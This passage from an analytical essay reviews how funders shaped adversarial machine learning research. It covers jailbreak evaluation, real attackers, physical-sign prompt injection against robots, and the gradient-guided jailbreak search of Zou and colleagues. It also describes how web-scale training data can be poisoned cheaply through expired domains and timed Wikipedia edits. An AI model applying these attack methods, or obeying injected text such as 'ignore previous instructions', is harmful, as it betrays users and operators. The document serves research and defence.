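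The most practical objection is that newer models are harder to attack, especially behind several layers of filters. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users and that average performance may have improved. But most models still produced harmful content under determined attack, and outsiders have difficulty testing complicated, secret defences. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat a recent experiment. Johnson reports that Anthropic decided to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which could solve part of this problem for the few groups it lets in.

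The paper's evidence does not fully support its 2026 title. The researchers show convincingly that progress is difficult to measure, but not that there has been none. They offer arguments and examples from six areas and don't track any defence over time. A filter that raises the time needed for a jailbreak from minutes to weeks would be real progress for a company, even if an expert could still bypass it.

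Their argument does explain why funders no longer set targets like GARD's. DARPA's scores needed an agreed measure of accuracy, a standard defence and a fixed attack. For jailbreaks, a different judge or a more patient attacker could change the result completely. The newer funders mostly describe the research they want and rely on experts to choose the projects. Applicants have fewer numerical targets to meet, but it is harder to tell afterwards what the money achieved.

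Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance the science. For science, they want narrow, formal problems on which people can measure progress. Small changes to images were once such a problem. Open Philanthropy instead prefers realistic agents, though it suggests one narrow project in its guide, which is to build a model that never helps anyone make a bomb. Even that is hard to score, because people without expert knowledge struggle to judge whether a model's instructions would work.

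## What the funded work left out, and how far funders caused it

The move to language models exposed gaps in the work funders had paid for when the field focused on images. DARPA deliberately left some subjects out of GARD. In other cases, nobody asked for the work, or a funder asked for it but the wider field did little of it.

### Text before chatbots

The field began with text. In 2004, researchers were fooling email spam filters, but after 2013 most of the work moved to images. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, observed that most research on adversarial machine learning concerned images and advised researchers to test defences on other kinds of data too.

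Funders did little to change this. DARPA made text optional when it announced GARD, two days before OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early model that could write passable paragraphs. IARPA added text models to TrojAI only in later rounds. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $320,000 to Robin Jia, probably the only recipient of its robustness grants that year who specialised in language. He and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage could make reading-comprehension programs answer questions about it wrongly.

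Language models have since become the field's largest subject, so funders missed what later mattered most. Earlier spending on them might not have helped much, though. Text models before 2022 mostly classified sentences or answered short questions, and a defence that kept an attacker from changing how a model classified a film review would have done little against jailbreaks. Research on searching efficiently over words would probably have been more useful, because that step has been difficult for automatic attacks on chatbots.

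### One model inside a larger system

Companies rarely rely on a single model to keep attackers out. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) pointed out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and that nobody knew how the field's standard threat model applied to vision models in real use. DARPA had excluded ordinary cybersecurity from GARD, but in the later phases it planned to study some defences that use the rest of the system, such as what it called "smart, active data collection". Open Philanthropy's $150,000 grant to the Berryville Institute was one of the few for analysing the risks of whole systems.

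The gap appears even at security conferences, where one would expect the most interest in complete systems. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), six researchers from two universities, Meta and two security companies reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those dealt only with deep learning.

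The researchers compared this work with Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, including those that rely on sending many test messages. All four layers combine machine learning with simpler techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer without immediate feedback to learn from, and may not even know that the detector uses a model.

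If layer i lets through a share pᵢ of the attacks that reach it, the share that gets past all four is

$$p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

A last layer that misses half of the attacks that reach it would score poorly on a leaderboard. But if each of the three earlier layers stops 90%, only one attack in 2,000 gets through all four. A skilled spammer would do better by designing messages to pass every layer. Even so, robust accuracy measures only the last layer, and a company might find it cheaper to improve another.

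*Ares* was an early attempt to study the wider contest between attacker and defender, using a simulation in which each learns from experience. Layered defences, such as Anthropic's misuse filters, have since become central to commercial AI. DARPA has also changed its position, and its SABER programme accepts attacks on the computer environment around a model.

### What attackers actually do

None of the main funders seems to have paid for a systematic study of real attackers, although protection against them was the usual justification for the research. GARD's manager could rely only on MITRE's short list of known cases. Apruzzese and colleagues report that people from industry repeatedly said "Real attackers guess" at a 2022 seminar on machine-learning security.

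Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence against this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from a commercial phishing detector, which flags fake web pages built to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used tricks that security staff have known for decades, and nothing suggested that any of them had computed a gradient.

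The sample is limited because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A perfect attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no expert would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove a negative and call for forensic methods that could show whether someone made an input with an algorithm.

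They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last team to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Academic papers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, but a criminal who pays staff by the hour might well prefer the third-place method because it was ready sooner. Only three of the 88 conference papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

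For classifiers, the evidence has changed little since then. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It argues that the most practical attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the same objection by arguing that an attacker could follow a similar strategy using random trials instead of gradients. That reply is reasonable, but it describes what attackers could do rather than what they have been seen doing.

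Official reports sound more alarming. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) that attacks on AI systems "are increasingly reported". But the institute draws on academic papers, so part of the increase may reflect more research. Real attacks do happen, as in Draper's example of the malware detector that criminals learned to fool, but it remains unproven that attackers need the sophisticated methods that most academic defences were built to stop.

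Language models have attracted the attackers who were missing before, since anyone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot is one. These attackers also mostly guess. Rando and colleagues note that most prompt injections are handwritten instructions, many of which simply tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. A better record of how people attacked spam filters and phishing detectors might have prepared researchers for such attacks.

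### Sound, sensors and written signs

DARPA asked for much more work on sound and other sensors than the field went on to do. In GARD's first phase, defence teams that chose to work on sound had to tell apart 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent. DARPA also planned for attacks on several sensors at once, though as of 2019 nobody had published such an attack.

The programme produced some research of this kind, including the speaker-identification study and Lo and Patel's attacks on video. The wider field has stayed small. Among the August 2026 papers that Waseda University's program rated at least 57% likely to belong on Carlini's list, only two titles plainly concern speech. One describes a backdoor in software that cleans up recordings, and the other describes an attack that keeps a speech model talking. The program is biased towards images, so it may have missed some work on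 sound.

There is little evidence so far that the neglect of sound did much harm. DARPA's insistence on physical tests looks better justified. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that attackers can take over the decisions of robots, drones and self-driving cars by placing words where a camera will see them, without hacking their software. The university's cartoon of this shows a fugitive holding up a sign that tells a police drone to ignore its instructions and reboot. At least six titles in the same group of August papers concern attacks on AI-controlled robots or defences against them.

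The Santa Cruz study is an experiment and doesn't show that criminals are holding up such signs. It describes an attack that DARPA's planners hadn't foreseen. They worried about stickers that make a model misread an object, but the models in the study read the sign correctly and then follow its instructions. A team that had protected its image classifier against patches would still have been unprepared for this attack.

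### Poisoned data for sixty dollars

Poisoning attacks attracted plenty of research. DARPA let GARD teams choose to study them, IARPA built TrojAI around backdoors, and the organisations that Microsoft interviewed in 2020 worried about poisoning most. But hundreds of papers assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker would get malicious data into the training set.

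Their first attack exploits how people share very large collections of pictures. Storing or republishing the pictures can be too expensive or legally risky, so the organisers publish a list of web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants the collection downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at the old address.

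The researchers looked up every domain name in ten such collections from two places on each of two dates in 2022. They counted a name as expired only if all four look-ups failed, then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. By buying the names that provided the most pictures per dollar, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.02% of the pictures in every collection and 0.79% in the most exposed one. Older collections were generally easier to poison because more of their names had expired.

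LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, and controlling 0.01% of them, about 40,000, would have cost $60. In earlier experiments, poisoning 0.01% of such a collection was often enough for an attack to work, and some attacks worked with 0.001%. In some of those experiments the attacker could also write the captions, which the buyer of an expired domain name can't do, so a working attack might cost more.

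The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes regular copies of its text that developers use for training. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the copying program visits articles in a predictable order, and an attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach a given page. If the program copies article i at time tᵢ and editors need a time Δ to undo a bad edit, then an edit made at time t ends up in the copy when

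$$t_i-\Delta\ \le\ t\ \le\ t_i$$

Editors may fix the live article soon afterwards, but the published copy keeps the false text.

Both problems have fairly easy remedies. The organisers of a picture collection can publish a cryptographic hash for each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that downloaders can reject altered pictures. The check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. Six of the ten collections adopted it after the researchers contacted them, and the researchers added it to the most popular download program. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying pages in a random order or waiting long enough for editors to correct them.

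Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind when they wrote. Still, they had found a practical weakness and got much of it fixed, which few papers on image robustness had achieved. Most of the nine researchers worked at Google, NVIDIA or the security company Robust Intelligence, so companies, with help from ETH Zurich, studied a question that public funders and foundations had mostly left alone. The same problem has since appeared in language models that look up documents before they answer. At least seven of the August 2026 titles are about false documents planted where such a model will find them.

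### Code that no longer runs

Researchers can re-test an old defence only if they can still run it. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of AI agents that break defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 that proposed clearly different image defences and linked to public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce only 46, or 22%. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. These failures don't make the papers wrong, as the researchers stress, but they would now make it hard for a sceptic to check the defences as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner checked those of 2018. Many other papers have no public code, including half of those in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample of security papers.

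DARPA was unusual in asking for upkeep. It required GARD's testing team to maintain a library of published attacks and to have the testbed ready for other users by the last phase. Two Six Labs did find another customer for Armory in JATIC, a testing project under the Pentagon's AI office. According to the company's *Open source strategy*, it began reworking Armory for JATIC in 2023 and planned to replace the GARD version with the result. *GARD-Armory*, the company's code page for the old version, refers all users outside GARD to a successor "under active development". An index of research software lists 73 open issues for the old version and no change to its code for more than two years, so the notice is at least that old too.

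This is better than abandonment, and DARPA had hoped somebody else would take over. Other tools have fared worse. Intel, which led one of GARD's teams, archived Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit* on 13 July 2026 and said it would provide no more fixes. Croce and colleagues, who founded RobustBench, wrote that a leaderboard "needs to be constantly updated" to be useful, but theirs lists no CIFAR-10 defence published since 2024.

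None of the usual ways of paying for research suits software maintenance very well. Contracts end, foundation grants pay for students who need new papers to get jobs, and companies stop supporting tools when their priorities change. A few permanent programmers would have cost much less than GARD and could have kept hundreds of defences available for testing.

### Did funders keep the field on images?

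There is a plausible case that funders caused the field's focus on images. DARPA made still images the only compulsory subject for GARD's defence teams and named Mądry's method as an example of the standard defence to beat. Open Philanthropy then gave its largest robustness grant of 2021 to Mądry, and several other grants to people who had worked with him. Professors train students in their own subjects, so grants to established image groups would tend to produce more image researchers.

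But the field had settled on images before most of this money arrived. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by the papers they cite and found three groups about robustness. These contain almost nothing from before 2014, grow slowly from about 2015 and grow rapidly from around 2017. The largest group, with 4,406 of the 6,154 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey from October 2018, already lists the attack libraries CleverHans, Foolbox and ART, and includes the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet among the common datasets. Carlini had already counted more than 1,000 papers five days before GARD was due to start.

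Open Philanthropy's May 2017 grant to Percy Liang came early enough to have influenced the field's initial focus on images, but it was a single grant and left Liang free to work on other subjects. Free datasets, cheap experiments and automatic scoring explain that focus much better.

Most of the research also came from countries where these funders funded little or no work. *Adversarial machine learning*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles by the countries of their authors' institutions. The last column of the table covers a set of heavily cited articles, about a tenth of the total.

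| Country | Articles, 2019 to 2024 | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Share of heavily cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% | 32% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 26% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | 395% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | 23% | 7% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | 89% | 6% |
| South Korea | 930 | 3% | 64% | 3% |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% | 4% |

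Nine of the ten most productive organisations are in China, and the tenth is in Singapore. The known GARD teams were American, and Open Philanthropy's robustness grants went to universities in the United States and to Tübingen in Germany. The United States and Germany are the only countries in the table where output fell. The grants probably didn't cause the fall, and it might have been steeper without them, but DARPA and Open Philanthropy clearly didn't produce the worldwide growth in papers.

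The counts are limited evidence of whether funders steered the field. They imply a total of about 33,000 articles, more than twice as many as Carlini's list, so ETO evidently defines the subject broadly, and it doesn't say how many of the articles concern images. American articles also have more influence than their number suggests, averaging 43 citations each compared with 26 for Chinese ones. A few well-funded American groups could have set an agenda that thousands of researchers elsewhere followed without money from the same funders. The best candidate for a paper that set such an agenda is Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper on adversarial training, but it appeared four years before Open Philanthropy's main round of grants.

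GARD is the most direct test of how much a funder could steer the field. DARPA's contracts required work on sound, video, physical attacks and combined sensors, but the wider field still did little work on most of them. If requiring work on sound didn't draw researchers to it, a similar requirement probably didn't keep them on images. The test is imperfect because GARD paid only about 13 teams and put images first. But researchers also began to leave image work while DARPA and the foundation were still paying, which is hard to explain if the money was keeping them there.

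On balance, funders reinforced a habit they hadn't created, so it is fairer to criticise them for the gaps they left open. By 2020 researchers had explained in several papers that small changes to pictures were a poor model of real attacks, and companies had told Microsoft what they lacked. Studying phishing pages, expired website names and broken code would have cost little relative to these budgets. Open Philanthropy could have paid for such work but mostly chose to support researchers it already admired. DARPA had less excuse in one respect, because it had identified many of the gaps itself, but it at least tried to fill some of them.

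### What language-model research inherited

The years spent on images look less wasteful given that researchers such as Kolter, Carlini and Tramèr brought a decade of experience to language models and knew how defences tend to fail. Athalye and colleagues had insisted in 2018 that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Rando and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. They point out that some recent defences randomly change the prompt or look for warning signs inside the model, ideas that had already failed for images, and that the first tests of several new defences overstated their strength.

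Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents 24 practice defences from Google's Self-Study repository, a GARD tool that DARPA had promoted as training for human attackers. One agent broke 75% of these exercises but only 13% of the defences in researchers' own untidy code. Another broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in researchers' code. The agents used models from early 2025, and current models are far more capable, but the comparison is a reason not to judge an attacker, human or AI, by neat exercises.

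Gradient-guided search is the clearest case of a method that transferred. An attacker can't shift a word slightly, as he can a pixel, so the jailbreak program of Zou and colleagues used the gradient to estimate what would happen if it replaced the word piece at position i with another one, v:

$$L(x_{i\to v})-L(x)\ \approx\ \nabla_{e_i}L\cdot(e_v-e_i)$$

L measures how far the model is from beginning a compliant answer, and e is the row of numbers that represents a word piece inside the model. The estimate is a linear approximation like the one Goodfellow and colleagues used for the panda image, but it is much less accurate for text because replacing a word is a large change. The program therefore uses the estimate only to list promising replacements, then runs the model on many of them and keeps the one that works best.

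Researchers have since used the attack on other targets. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* uses it to choose which values to change in a file. Testing more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the most important places. The method has been less dominant on chatbots than it was on images. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random.

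Certified defences have transferred much less well. One of the most successful for images is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer gets at least a share p₁ of the votes and no other answer gets more than p₂, then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result:

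$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

The strength of the noise is σ, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, an R of that size allows every value to change by about three steps out of 255.

The proof needs a fixed set of answers and a limit on the size of the change, and jailbreaks have neither. Rando and colleagues conclude that nobody can quantify the security of any existing language model defence in a well-defined way. Researchers still work on certificates, and three of the August 2026 titles on Waseda University's list mention certified or certifiable protection for newer systems. One covers long conversations with a language model, another the documents it retrieves, and the third physical attacks on what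 a robot's camera sees. The camera is probably the easiest case, because a patch covers a limited part of the picture and researchers can again state exactly what the attacker may change.
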